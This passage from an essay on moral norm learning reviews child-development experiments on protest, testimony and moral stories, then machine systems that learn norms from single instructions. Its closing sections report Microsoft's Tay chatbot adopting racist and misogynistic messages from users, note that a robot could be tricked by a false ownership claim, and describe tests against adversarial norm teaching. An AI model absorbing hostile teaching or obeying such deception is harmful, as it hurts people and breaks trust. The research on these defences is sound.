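In most trials, however, the children did not protest. Even the group that protested most did so in only 39% of trials, compared with 20% for rubbish without teaching signals. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some children were too shy to speak up. Rakoczy and colleagues' results support this, since children who rarely corrected Max during a warm-up also tended to object less during the games. The measure of protest was also generous, because telling the adult that the puppet "does it differently"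 counted as much as telling the puppet that it should not do it that way.

In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, three-year-olds also inferred a norm from a single cue, whether the adult acted as if the action were of a familiar type. The experiment with rubbish removed that cue too. Grueneisen (2019) lists further studies in which preschoolers inferred arbitrary rules from watching adults or from slight hints in what they heard.

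### Teaching signals

The psychologists Csibra and Gergely have proposed that humans have a specific adaptation for learning from teachers, which they call natural pedagogy. Adults catch a child's eye or say "Look!" to signal that they are teaching. A child who notices the signal assumes that the adult is passing on general knowledge about a kind of thing, not just a fact about the object in front of them.

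Suppose a mother picks up a letter addressed to a neighbour and puts it, unopened, on the hall shelf. If her daughter happens to see this, she may learn only where that letter is. If the mother first looks at her and says "Look!", the theory predicts that the girl will conclude that this is what people do with other people's letters. This could explain how one demonstration teaches a norm, because the child takes the signal as a cue to generalise and does not need repeated examples to find out whether she should.

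The experiments with odd objects show that children do not need teaching signals, since they also protested after watching a stranger who ignored them. It is less clear whether the signals help. The difference between the groups that saw a deliberate act with and without the signals was not statistically significant, but each group had only 16 children. The published confidence interval for the first experiment implies that children who saw no teaching signals could have protested anywhere from 0.3 to 1.75 times as often as those who did, so teaching might have tripled the rate of protest or had no effect. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) suggest that children can draw a general conclusion without being taught but rely on it more if somebody taught them.

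### Being told that an act is wrong

Instruction can teach children a norm even when nothing about the act suggests one. In *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017) showed 120 seven-year-olds pictures of aliens doing 12 strange but apparently harmless things, such as covering their heads with sticks or sprinkling blue water into a big puddle. The experimenter asked the children whether each act was "wrong" or "OK".

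The study had four groups of 30 children. One group heard that each act was disgusting and gross, and another heard that it was angering and irritating. A third heard neither description but sat in a room that smelled of fart spray, because some psychologists think feeling disgust is enough to make people condemn an act. The control group only saw the pictures.

Both kinds of testimony roughly tripled the odds that a child would call an act wrong, compared with the control group. The smell had no reliable effect. The pattern was similar for the first act each child judged, so two short sentences of testimony were enough to change children's judgments.

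Children who heard testimony called about 4.5 of the 12 acts wrong. The published totals imply that the other two groups averaged between three and four, so testimony changed the verdict on only one or two acts, a smaller effect than "tripled" may suggest. The totals also show that seven-year-olds call a fair number of harmless acts wrong without any encouragement.

Giving reasons worked better. In a second study, an experimenter told 30 more seven-year-olds that the acts hurt others, were unfair, hurt the aliens themselves, or were weird. The children called about seven of the 12 acts wrong. Some reasons suited the act, such as that filling a forest with cotton balls harms other things. Others made little sense, such as that aliens hurt others by painting their own faces white. The children accepted the poor reasons as readily as the good ones.

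### Three months later

Researchers have seldom tested whether such lessons last. In the experiments with games and odd objects, the puppet appeared soon after the demonstration and used the same objects. Rottman and colleagues, however, invited the children from their second study back after about three months, and 28 came. A new experimenter showed them the same 12 pictures without any testimony.

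The number of acts that each child called wrong had fallen from about 7 to 4.4 on average. The odds of calling an act wrong were still about 2.4 times as high as in the first study's control group, although that group was a different sample of children. Two-thirds of the individual verdicts were the same as before, compared with the 48% or so that would have matched by chance if the answers on the two occasions had been unrelated. Part of this difference could come from stable facts unrelated to the lesson, such as some children being stricter than others.

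At the first visit, the children mostly explained their answers with the reasons they had heard, except when they had heard that an act was weird. Three months later, they still gave some of the same verdicts, but their explanations no longer matched those reasons. Their new explanations resembled the ones that children in the first study had made up for themselves.

Transfer is separate from retention. The puppet experiments test one kind of transfer, because the child has to apply what she learned from one person to someone else. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) call such conclusions agent-neutral and think children draw them as quickly as they learn the games. But none of these experiments tested whether a child who had learned that one act was wrong would also condemn a similar act that nobody had mentioned.

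### Whether the norms are moral

If children did infer a norm from this act, it was a convention, because a norm about pushing a snail shell with a piece of wood has almost no moral content.

*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises a further problem by arguing that the rules that define a game are not social norms. A chess player who moves a bishop sideways along a row has stopped playing chess but has not wronged anybody. If so, a child who corrects Max may be telling him what daxing is, much as she might tell him that a cow is not a horse. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also examine how much the method can reveal about children's understanding of norms. Rakoczy and colleagues accept that a command such as "Take the stick!" could express only a preference, which is why they compared it with a control condition.

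The study of alien behaviour comes closer to morals, because the children judged whether acts were wrong and often explained their answers by harm or unfairness. Rottman and colleagues take these explanations as a sign that the judgements were moral and not conventional. But they did not ask the children Turiel's question, whether the act would still be wrong if the aliens had no rule against it. About a quarter of the explanations in the first study said only that the act was weird or unnecessary, and a child might say the same about a breach of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school.

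Even if the judgements were moral, the children may not have learned a new moral norm. A seven-year-old already believes that hurting others is wrong. When an adult tells her that filling the forest with cotton balls hurts others, she learns a supposed fact about cotton balls and applies the norm she already has. Rottman (2020) points out that earlier research in general changed children's moral beliefs indirectly, by changing relevant non-moral beliefs.

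Testimony about disgust is a better candidate for teaching a new norm, since it mentions no victim. Many of the children did mention harm when they explained their answers, so they might still have assumed that a disgusting act must hurt someone. Rottman and colleagues doubt this, because children in the control group mentioned harm just as often when they called an act wrong. They think the children judged first and then looked for a respectable reason. Only 5.9% of the explanations in the disgust group mentioned disgust, even though the adult had just mentioned it. If their interpretation is right, the testimony changed the children's moral verdicts directly, by a process the children could not describe.

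### Rules that nobody made

In the experiments with odd objects, the adult had made up a pointless act on the spot, so the children who corrected the puppet were enforcing a rule that didn't exist. Schmidt and colleagues call this "promiscuous normativity" and point out that the children inferred how people ought to act from how one person did act, a step that Hume said no description can justify.

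Children cannot infer a norm from every act they see. Schmidt and colleagues think they do so mainly when an act is deliberate but has no obvious purpose. If a woman uses a stick to get a ball out from under the sofa, her goal explains what she is doing. If she pushes rubbish around with a stick for no apparent reason, a child may conclude that this is how it is done.

Any learner can learn faster by needing less evidence. The logistic unit did so at a high learning rate, but it then misjudged the case in which the owner had given permission. Three-year-olds may also be trading accuracy for speed. This probably works well for conventions, because a child who follows an unnecessary rule about sticks loses very little, whereas one who misses a real rule may be scolded. With moral norms, a false rule also harms other people, because the child will blame them for something harmless.

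Adults can also talk children out of a correct judgement. Han and Harris (2017), in *The Role of Adult Testimony in Children's Moral Decision Making*, asked 124 children aged three to five about new moral transgressions. The children judged them correctly on their own, but counter-intuitive testimony from adults affected their answers at every age. Fast learning from testimony therefore depends heavily on good teachers.

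### Years of correction

By the time a three-year-old meets the puppet, other people have been correcting her for years. *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) counted how often mothers do this. Observers visited 26 American families for two and a half hours when a child was 14 months old, and returned to most of them at 19 and 24 months. They recorded every time the mother tried to stop the child from doing something or expressed disapproval.

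There were 1,861 such occasions in the 72 visits, or 10.3 an hour. Most concerned mess and inconvenience (56.0%) or the child's own safety (37.6%). Only 120, or 6.4%, concerned harm to others, such as hitting a brother or biting a parent.

Essler (2022) describes moral transgressions as quite infrequent in young children's lives compared with the other kinds, which fits the claim that moral examples are scarce. But 120 occasions in 180 hours is one every 90 minutes. At that rate, a child who spent ten waking hours a day with her mother would receive about 2,400 corrections a year for harming others and more than 37,000 corrections of all kinds. These figures are rough and probably too high for many families, because every child in the study had an older brother or sister at home and the observers timed their visits to include a meal.

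A pretrained Delphi already did well with slightly fewer labelled judgements than the 2,400 corrections. But the corrections are far less varied, since most presumably concern a few familiar acts.

Parents often have to repeat a correction before a child complies. In *From Discipline to Internalization*, Hoffman (2000) uses the term "discipline encounter" for an episode in which a parent tries to change a child's behaviour against the child's will. In Hoffman's study of preschoolers in the 1960s, the average encounter took two or three attempts, and one took 17. The children eventually gave in in over 80% of encounters. Hoffman argues that guilt and moral motivation begin in these frequent episodes, especially those in which the child has hurt somebody.

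The way mothers intervene could also help a child to distinguish moral rules from others. In Dahl's study, 90% of mothers' commands about harm to others were direct, such as "Don't hit your brother", compared with 76% for dangerous acts and 73% for inconvenient ones. Mothers gave way or compromised in 2.5% of cases of harm to others, 7.0% of cases of dangerous acts and 10.3% of cases of inconvenient ones. The children's own risky behaviour threatened more serious injuries than their hitting and biting did, so greater danger does not explain why mothers were firmer about harm to others.

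No child could learn the distinction from one such episode. A direct command is only about 1.2 times as likely when a child hits somebody as when she climbs on something dangerous, so she can learn very little from a command alone. The difference would become clear over hundreds of episodes. Explanations are much more informative, since 63% of those that mothers gave after a child harmed someone else mentioned the harm, and practically none of those they gave after other acts did. But mothers gave an explanation on only 41% of all occasions, and a 14-month-old understands few of the words.

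### What a single example adds

One act or one sentence can change which acts a child objects to or calls wrong, and some of the change may last for months. None of the experiments shows that a child can learn what a norm is from one example. When a three-year-old corrects the puppet, she has just learned which movement to use. She already expected that some ways of acting are right, that they also apply to newcomers, and that it is acceptable to say so. A seven-year-old who condemns the aliens likewise applies her own ideas of harm and fairness to a sentence about cotton balls.

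This favours the view that children learn moral norms quickly largely by applying what they already know, but it does not prove that they acquired that earlier knowledge slowly. Csibra and Gergely would attribute part of it to an inherited readiness to learn from teachers, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that children look for norms because they are motivated early on to identify with their group. The two-year-olds' weaker results do not settle whether the knowledge was acquired slowly, because two-year-olds have had less time to learn to talk as well as less time to learn about norms.

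Premise 4, that people learn morals quickly, is therefore true in a limited sense. A child can learn in a moment that a particular act is wrong, but perhaps only because other people have already spent years correcting her.

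## What children learn from moral stories

When an adult tells a child that an act is wrong, the child may not know why anyone would do it or what would happen as a result. A story can show her both together. In a few minutes of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", she hears why a shepherd boy lies, what he says, what he loses by lying and what his neighbours come to think of him. Stories can also show her situations she has never experienced, such as a betrayal or a death.

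Psychologists have tested how much children learn this way by reading them a single story and then watching how they behave.

### The case for stories and exemplars

The psychologist Paul Vitz argued in 1990 that stories are central to moral development. He distinguished thinking in general statements from thinking in narratives, which follow particular people through particular events, and thought moral psychologists had neglected narrative. William Bennett, who edited a popular collection of moral tales, called such literature a "rich quarry of moral literacy" (quoted in Lewin, *Between Horror and Boredom*, 2020). Narvaez (2002) questions whether children become morally literate by reading moral stories, and notes that little research had addressed the claim.

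A related tradition in moral education uses exemplars, admirable people whom students are meant to emulate. In *Why do We Need to Employ Exemplars in Moral Education?*, the educational psychologist Hyemin Han gives several reasons why this might work. Students who compare themselves with someone better may want to close the gap, and watching a good act can produce an uplifting emotion that makes them want to help others. Students who emulate someone, rather than just imitate them, also work out what lies behind the behaviour and can act in the same spirit in a different situation.

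Han adds an argument from AI. Programmers used to write if-then rules for computers, such as a rule for diagnosing diabetes from blood sugar and weight loss. These programs worked acceptably on well-defined problems but badly on cases the rules did not cover. Neural networks, which learn from examples, handle irregular cases better. Han concludes that students who learn only rules will also struggle outside the classroom, and that they need exemplars.

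This argument depends on two different meanings of "example". A network's training examples are enormous numbers of good and bad cases, none of which has to be admirable, while a moral exemplar is one admirable person. The success of neural networks is therefore a reason to show students many varied cases, but not to expect much from one story about one hero. Han accepts that people also learn through emotions such as admiration, and replies that this complexity makes exemplars even more necessary. But that complexity could equally mean that what works for networks does not work for students.

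Han also sees a danger in learning from examples. Language models trained on biased text reproduce its biases, and a student with admirable teachers may still absorb the values of a society that admires the wrong things. Han therefore wants students to reflect on and discuss exemplars.

### Telling the truth after a story

*Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) tested three famous stories on 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child guessed toys from their sounds in a game. The experimenter then put a new toy behind the child, told her not to look, and left the room for a minute while a hidden camera recorded her. Of the 268 children, 198 peeked.

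The experimenter came back, read the child a picture book and asked whether she had peeked. One group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying. The others heard one of three stories about honesty: "Pinocchio", in which the puppet's nose grows when he lies; "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which the wolf eats the boy and his sheep; or "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", in which George admits to cutting down the tree and his father praises him for telling the truth.

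*Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three stories about honesty. The researchers expected all three to reduce lying, but only the one about Washington reliably did, by about 18 percentage points. Half of the children who had peeked still lied after hearing it.

Lee and colleagues then told another 60 children a version with a different ending, in which George lies and his father takes away his axe. This version had no reliable effect. The researchers concluded that stories work better when they emphasise the benefits of honesty than when they emphasise the negative consequences of lying. However, they compared the two versions only with the tortoise story, not with each other.

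Sai and colleagues compared the two kinds of story directly, using Chinese tales and 108 children aged five and six, all of whom had peeked. After a story in which a boy admits to picking his uncle's flowers and his uncle praises him, 36% confessed. After a story in which a father punishes his son for lying, 14% did, and after a neutral story about a man who practises with his sword every morning, 8% did. The story about praise worked reliably better than the one about punishment. Its advantage over the neutral story could be anything from modest to very large, because each group had only 36 children.

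*The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour* (Liang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) repeated the test with 160 Chinese children aged 7 to 11. It classed 79% of those who heard the Washington story as honest, compared with 43% of those who heard the tortoise story. But it counted children who had never peeked as honest, although they had resisted the temptation before the story began. The paper also gives two different figures for the same control group. The Washington story made no reliable difference to 11-year-olds, but nearly all of them were honest without it.

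Other researchers have had less success. Sai and colleagues mention a Romanian study in which neither kind of story increased confessions among children aged three to six. Ding, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested 383 children of the same ages and found that stories about the rewards of honesty worked only if the experimenter also encouraged the children to be like the main character. Lee and colleagues had likewise encouraged the children who heard the Washington story to be like George. Sai and colleagues gave no such encouragement and their story still worked, so it may not always be necessary.

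These experiments measure whether children act on a norm, not whether they have learned that it exists. Most of the children had probably heard many times that lying is wrong. They may have learned from the Washington story that an adult might be pleased with a child who owns up. A child could act on this fact about adults without caring about honesty.

Another result counts somewhat against this explanation. Sai and colleagues told some children, without any story, that the experimenter would be happy if they told the truth. Only 14% of those who had peeked confessed, compared with 37% of those who heard both this promise and the story about the flowers. The promise alone did not produce the higher rate, but the children who heard the story also had more time before they had to answer. All these researchers questioned the children within minutes of the story, so nobody knows whether the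 effect would last until the next day.

### Finding the moral

To apply a story to her own life, a child has to look beyond its details. In *Moral Theme Comprehension in Children*, Narvaez, Gleason and colleagues (1999) tested whether third graders, fifth graders and university students could do this. *Explaining the moral of the story* (Walker and Lombrozo, 2017) describes one of the tasks. A character stops for petrol, pays, receives too much change and gives the extra money back. The pupils then had to pick another story with the same theme. One option had the same setting, another the same character, and a third the same actions, with someone paying a restaurant bill and getting change. In the correct option, the character returned sweets that did not belong to him. The most common choice was the story with the same actions, and the third graders, who are usually eight or nine, did no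 better than chance.

Younger children can be even more literal. Mares and Acosta showed five-year-olds a television programme in which characters first fear a three-legged dog and then accept him. The programme was meant to teach tolerance of people who are different, but some children concluded that "You should be kind to three-legged dogs." *The moral, or the story?* (Rottman, Zizik and colleagues, 2020) reports that some even became less tolerant of people with disabilities. Presumably they remembered the characters' fear better than the happy ending.

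Children also replace the intended moral with one they already know. Foo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Pretesting Promotes Theme Extraction but Not Generalization From Moral Stories*, report that five- and six-year-olds have taken "The Three Little Pigs" to be a warning about strangers. The story is meant to teach the value of hard work, but adults often warn young children about strangers, and the wolf at the door fits that warning. So earlier learning can mislead children about a story as well as help them understand it.

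### Asking children why

Walker and Lombrozo tested whether explaining events in a story helps children understand its moral. An experimenter read picture books to 48 children aged five and six, stopping twice in each book to ask a question. In one book, tall villagers laugh at a short boy called Jocko and later make friends with him. Half the children had to explain an event ("why was Jocko sad?") and the other half only had to confirm it ("was Jocko sad?"). On four tests of understanding the moral, the children who explained got an average of 2.7 right and the others 1.8. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so explaining had not just made the first group pay more attention.

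In a second experiment with 96 children, the researchers added a group who heard the moral stated outright. Across five tests, the children who explained scored 3.6, those who were told the moral scored 3.0, and those who only confirmed events scored 2.9. One test asked for advice about a real situation. The experimenter and her brother each had a dollar to spend on their mother's birthday, and a big bunch of flowers cost two dollars. Children who had heard a story about working together could apply its moral by suggesting that the two share the cost. Across the two stories used, 84% of the children who had explained applied the moral, as did 72% of those who had been told it and 63% of those who had only confirmed events. Only the difference between 84% and 63% was statistically reliable.

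Only 9% of the children's explanations in this experiment mentioned the moral. Walker and Lombrozo suggest that looking for an explanation makes children think about general reasons, such as how it feels when others leave you out, even if they talk about Jocko. However, every group heard a story, and some children would surely have thought of sharing the cost of the flowers without one.

The second experiment also suggests that earlier tests may have underestimated children. This time the experimenter explained beforehand that a lesson is what the author wants people to learn. Children who only confirmed events scored no better than chance on two of the tests in the first experiment, but above chance on both in the second. Some children who seem to miss a story's lesson may therefore not know what adults mean by "lesson".

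Other kinds of questioning have helped children less. Foo and colleagues asked 30 children questions about the moral before reading them the story, and compared them with 30 who did a drawing task instead. The questions helped the children state the moral afterwards but not apply it to new situations.

### Beavers and art classes

Many children's books are about animals that behave like people, which makes it harder for a child to connect the story with her own life. Larsen, Lee and Ganea (2018) read children aged four to six a story about learning to share. According to Rottman and colleagues, the children gave more away afterwards if the main character was a child, but not if it was a raccoon in an otherwise identical story.

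The psychologist Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues wondered whether animal stories worked less well because the animals were unfamiliar. According to the National University of Singapore's *Tails of truth* (2025), many children in Singapore do not know raccoons, so the researchers tested honesty stories there on more than 200 children aged three to six. A second university summary, *Can classic moral stories with anthropomorphized animal characters promote children's honesty?* (2025), reports that stories about elephants and rats still worked less well than stories about people. The stories made three- and four-year-olds more honest but not five- and six-year-olds, although Sai and colleagues think an unsuitable comparison group hid the effect on the older children.

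Rottman and colleagues studied a harder kind of change, from one view of fairness to another. Each child divided eight stickers or tattoos between two other children, one of whom had done three times as much work. Some children split the prizes equally, and others gave more to the child who had done more. The researchers then presented the case for the principle the child had not used, and a different experimenter asked the child to divide prizes again.

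The first stories were about beavers sharing out wood. In one version, a beaver called Benny cannot sleep because beavers with longer teeth have much bigger dams. A comparison group heard only facts about beavers, such as their see-through eyelids. Other children heard no story, but an adult told them in 59 words that there was a much better way to divide the stickers, and why. In the last experiment, the researchers wrote a new story about a teacher who gives out prizes in an art class and made a video in which the teacher describes the same events herself.

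| What the child heard | Children who changed to the other principle |
|---|---|
| Facts about beavers | 22% |
| Story about beavers sharing wood | 23% |
| Short statement about the stickers | 67% |
| Story about the art class | 44% |
| The art teacher's own account, on video | 50% |

The beaver story had no effect on how children divided the sticker prizes, yet 77% of those who heard it agreed with its principle when asked about beavers. They had understood the story but did not apply it to stickers. The children also generally managed a task about people dividing firewood. The change of situation therefore made the principle hard to apply, not just the change from animals to people.

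The art class story was about children and prizes, and one pupil did three times as much as the other, as in the task. The teacher announced the new rule to her class and explained why it was fair. Children who heard the story did not have to work out the moral themselves, because the teacher's announcement was the kind of statement that had worked without any story. That may be why the story and the video had about the same effect.

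When 68 of the children came back about three weeks later, 54% of those who had heard the art class story and 64% of those who had watched the video used the principle they had learned. These figures may overstate the effect of the lessons, because the researchers had left out 21 children who could not say what the teacher thought was fair. The comparison figure of 22% also comes from children tested twice in one session, and more children might change their minds over three weeks without any lesson.

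### The wolf and the dog

In one of Aesop's fables, a starving wolf meets a well-fed dog, who says his master would feed the wolf too. The wolf is ready to go with him until he notices that a collar has worn the fur from the dog's neck. When he learns that the master chains the dog up, he goes back to the forest, still hungry.

The usual moral of the fable of the wolf and the dog is that freedom is worth more than comfort. Lewin describes how the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau once saw a girl weeping over this fable. She identified with the dog, and the story had made her long for the wolf's freedom. Rousseau thought she had misunderstood it and should have learned moderation. He believed that fables confuse children and may even make them worse. John Locke was less critical and valued Aesop mainly because the fables entertain children and so help them learn to read. He also thought the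 morals would be useful to them as adults.

A child could take at least five lessons from the fable, and they lead to different choices. Suppose an older boy offers her the best seat on the school bus every day if she carries his bag.

| What the child learns from the fable | What she does about the seat |
|---|---|
| Freedom is worth more than comfort | Refuses, however much she would like the seat |
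| Find out the price before you accept | Asks how heavy the bag is, and may accept |
| Be careful of strangers who offer you nice things | Refuses only if she does not know the boy |
| If you serve someone, he will look after you | Accepts |
| Dogs should not wear collars | Sees no connection with the fable |

All of these lessons are consistent with the plot. A child who identifies with the wolf will probably prefer the first, and one who has just had a talk about strangers may choose the third. The person telling the fable can also influence which lesson she learns. If her father adds that the wolf would rather be hungry than chained, he makes the first lesson more likely. If he asks why the wolf went home, she has to think about the wolf's reasons, which should at least help her see that the story is about more than collars.

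A second story could help as well. Suppose she next hears about a caged bird that escapes although it will have to find its own food. The bird is not a stranger's victim, and it doesn't need to ask what it must give up for food because it already knows life in a cage, so the two stories share the choice of freedom over food. Learning from what the stories share is statistical learning on a very small scale, and it may be why parents rarely tell just one fable.

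Lewin questions Rousseau's assumption that the fable has a single correct interpretation. He thinks a teacher may reasonably simplify a tale to one moral, as long as she does so deliberately and remembers that it can be read in other ways. There is more reason to steer children towards one answer when hardly anyone disputes the rule, as with not lying. Adults disagree about whether to give up freedom for comfort, so a teacher might do better to let children argue about it.

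### Whether one story is enough

If a child misses the moral of a story, hearing it again may not help her much. Foo and colleagues describe an experiment in which six- to eight-year-olds watched a video story repeatedly. They came to judge the characters in more depth, but they still could not identify the main lesson. Teaching has also had limited success. In another study, eight- and nine-year-olds took 14 lessons on the themes of stories. Afterwards they recognised the morals they had discussed when these came up in new stories, but they could not work out an unfamiliar moral.

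Giving children different examples of the same idea may work better, though the evidence for this isn't about morals. Walker and Lombrozo describe an experiment in which four-year-olds explained why a caterpillar might want to look like a snake, and then explained a similar case about rats. This made them more likely to understand how a beetle could protect itself by looking like something else. Young children therefore have trouble seeing past the details of stories in general, not only those with morals.

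Older children also get more from a single story or speech. In the art class experiment, 63% of eight-year-olds switched to the other principle straight away, compared with 36% of six-year-olds. Lessons favouring equal shares tended to work better than lessons favouring rewards for work, and most young children prefer equal shares to begin with. Both results suggest that a story works best when it builds on something the child already understands.

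A single story can therefore lead some children to admit a misdeed or share prizes differently, at least if it closely resembles their own situation or an adult helps them see the connection. But these children already knew about lying and fairness. None of the experiments shows a child learning an entirely new moral norm from a story whose moral nobody had stated or discussed. Stories thus support premise 4 less strongly than direct instruction does, because a child who is told "don't read other people's letters" at least knows which act the speaker means.

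## Machines built to learn a norm from one instruction or one story

Some engineers have designed systems to learn a norm from one sentence or one story, so that a robot doesn't have to learn it through repeated mistakes. Parents can correct a toddler thousands of times a year because most of her mistakes do little damage, but the owner of a household robot will have less patience if it throws away hundreds of belongings before learning not to. Most of these systems store norms as explicit rules rather than in a network's weights, so they come close to the kind of mechanism that would be needed if the argument against gradient descent is right.

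### Why tell a robot the rule

Besides avoiding serious mistakes, another reason to teach a robot by telling it things is that many norms hold only for a particular household or person. No dataset records who owns which mug in a given kitchen, and the answer can change when someone lends a mug to a guest. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) presents a system designed for such settings. One of its examples is a rubbish-collecting robot, which should discard an empty drink can but keep a full one or a treasured photograph, although nobody can list every such object in advance. Programs that derive rules from examples usually start with a large, fixed set of examples, but a robot encounters them one at a time while it works.

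Explicit rules are also easier to check. If a robot refuses to clear a table, its owner can read the rule that stopped it and replace that rule with a better one. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, adds that researchers can prove how a system of explicit rules will behave, and that people without technical training could teach such a system in ordinary language.

These reasons make a strong engineering case for one-shot learning of conventions and personal wishes, but a weak one for moral norms. A robot has to learn on the spot whose mug is whose, or who may hear about a patient's prescriptions. The norm against hurting people, however, is the same in every household, so a manufacturer could teach it before selling the robot, using as many written examples as needed.

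### "No Baxter, that's mine!"

Suppose a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and somebody calls out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" Tan and colleagues point out that the robot can learn three things from this: the mug belongs to Casey, the robot must not pick it up, and the reason is that it belongs to Casey. Their system stores the three separately, as a probability that Casey owns the mug, a permission for that one object, and a general rule. A typical rule looks like this:

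forbid trash if ownedBy any

The rule bans throwing away anything that someone owns. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet has an owner, the ban applies with a strength of 0.75, and the robot obeys it if that strength is above a threshold the user sets. The robot may do anything that no rule forbids.

The system can learn a rule from examples or from an instruction. When somebody forbids an action on one object, it starts with a blanket ban on the action and adds conditions, such as an owner or a colour, until the ban covers few enough of the objects that people have allowed. When somebody states a rule, it starts with that rule and narrows it in the same way. Tan and colleagues justify narrowing by how people talk. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may only mean "while I'm using it", but almost never means that the robot should leave everybody's things alone. The system therefore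 never widens an instruction. If no narrowed version fits what people have already allowed, it does not add the rule. Narrowing is one way to fill the gaps that, according to Malle and colleagues, every instruction leaves.

A rule the robot already knows can help it work out who owns what. Suppose the rule bans throwing away anything a person owns, and the robot gives a 30% chance that Alexis owns a jar and, independently, a 50% chance that Blake does. The chance that at least one of them owns it, and so that the ban applies, is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. If somebody then tells the robot not to throw the jar away, the chance that Alexis owns it rises by Bayes' rule to 0.30/0.65, or 46%, and the chance that Blake does rises to 0.50/0.65, or 77%. The instruction could also mean that the robot's rules are wrong, so the system revises them if they conflict with more than 10% of the permissions people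 have given.

The researchers tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five each, and nobody owned the other five. The system had to learn three rules from examples alone: not to throw away anyone's blocks, not to pick up those of one particular person, and not to collect red ones. When it had examples for all 20 blocks, its rules gave the right answer 99.5% of the time. With examples for only five blocks, the figure was 78.7%, compared with 58.3% for a system that allowed everything. The rules learned from five blocks often differed considerably from the real ones. In another test, the system had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and received a correction after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, whereas a system without rules would have made 15, so it learned quickly but needed more than one example.

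The only demonstration that uses a single instruction is a video of a real Baxter robot. A user stops the robot from discarding a red object by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!", and it then leaves the user's other red objects alone too. It extends the reprimand to those objects only with the help of statistical learning, using a classifier that predicts an object's owner from its position, its colour and when each person last handled it.

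In the same video, a second person tells the robot to throw away something it believes the first user owns. The robot refuses and apologises, but it obeys when the second person claims to be the object's only owner. Tan and colleagues present this as a sign that the robot can handle norms that protect a particular owner, though a thief could also get it to obey by claiming to be the only owner.

The robot's vocabulary limits what anyone can teach it. Tan and colleagues suggest drawing on Matthias Scheutz's work to extend it. In 2017, Scheutz and colleagues demonstrated robots that could learn about a new object or action from spoken instructions and use that knowledge immediately. A robot with this ability could learn what an envelope is and then learn a rule about envelopes.

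### From a sentence to a norm

Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus's system, described in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, turns a sentence into a norm frame, a record with slots for a behaviour, a context, an evaluation and a prevalence. "You should not eat on the bus" fills the first three slots with eating, the bus and "impermissible". "People rarely eat on the bus" fills the prevalence slot with "rarely". Unlike Malle and colleagues, Olson and Forbus do not require a norm to be both widely followed and demanded, because people can condemn cheating and still cheat often.

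A parser translates the sentence into logical statements. The system then uses handwritten rules to find an evaluation, a behaviour and a place in these statements. "Should" and plain commands express duties, "can" and "may" make an act optional, and "do not" forbids it. The rules also help with ambiguous words. In "You can run in the park", "run" could describe flowing water, but the rules are written to find something a person does.

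The system then treats the sentence as evidence, using Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability that can leave some weight uncommitted. For each sentence, it assigns a weight of 0.9 to the sentence's claim and 0.1 to "unknown". The belief in a claim is the weight that directly supports it, and its plausibility is all the weight that does not contradict it. The system accepts a claim if the average of the two is at least 0.9. After a friend says "Do not eat on the bus," the belief that eating there is impermissible is 0.9 and its plausibility is 1. The average is 0.95, so the system accepts the claim after one sentence.

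Now suppose the driver says "You may eat on the bus." Dempster's rule multiplies the weights of the two sentences:

| | Driver: optional (0.9) | Driver: unknown (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Friend: impermissible (0.9) | Contradiction, 0.81 | Impermissible, 0.09 |
| Friend: unknown (0.1) | Optional, 0.09 | Unknown, 0.01 |

The rule discards the weight on the contradiction and divides the other weights by their sum, 0.19. Each claim now has a belief of 0.47 and a plausibility of 0.53, so the system accepts neither. If a second friend also says "Do not eat on the bus," the belief that eating there is impermissible rises to 0.91, and the system accepts the ban again.

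With these weights, the system accepts whichever of two answers leads by one sentence, no matter how many sentences it has already received. It learns quickly because so little evidence can change its answer. If 100 people say that eating on the bus is optional and 101 forbid it, the system accepts the ban, and one more sentence calling it optional undoes the ban.

Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that expressed norms, half about what people should do and half about what they do, and on 135 other sentences, such as "Karli yelled in the library". It recognised all 100 norms and mistook four of the other sentences for norms. It also correctly answered all 94 questions about the norms. However, every question was about something the system had just been told, so the test did not measure whether it could apply a norm to a new case. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial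 Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, leave that for future work, giving the example of a learner that would extend a ban on smoking in homes to coffee shops.

### Teachers who lie

Olson uses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter, as an example of a learner that accepts bad norms as readily as good ones. Tay learned from the people who talked to it and soon began posting racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft took it down within a day.

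In their 2023 version, Olson and Forbus added moral axioms that no teacher can override. Four forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and keeping them from resources, and a fifth requires helping others. The system derives more specific verdicts by combining the axioms with facts about the world. To judge kicking a dog, for example, it finds in its knowledge base that a dog is an agent, that kicking an agent harms it, and that harming an agent is impermissible. It therefore classifies kicking a dog as impermissible, no matter how often somebody tells it that doing so is good. It uses what people tell it only if it cannot derive a verdict from the axioms.

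The researchers tested this with 109 transgressions, 34 moral and 75 conventional, from studies that used Turiel's method. They reversed every verdict to create an "Inverted World", in which people ought to hit each other and eat with their fingers. A good learner should adopt the new table manners but refuse to approve of hitting.

| What the system should do | Without axioms | With axioms |
|---|---|---|
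| Reject a reversed moral prohibition | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Reject a reversed moral duty | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Adopt a reversed convention | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The system rejected the reversal of one convention, the rule against talking back to a teacher, because its knowledge base linked talking back to harm.

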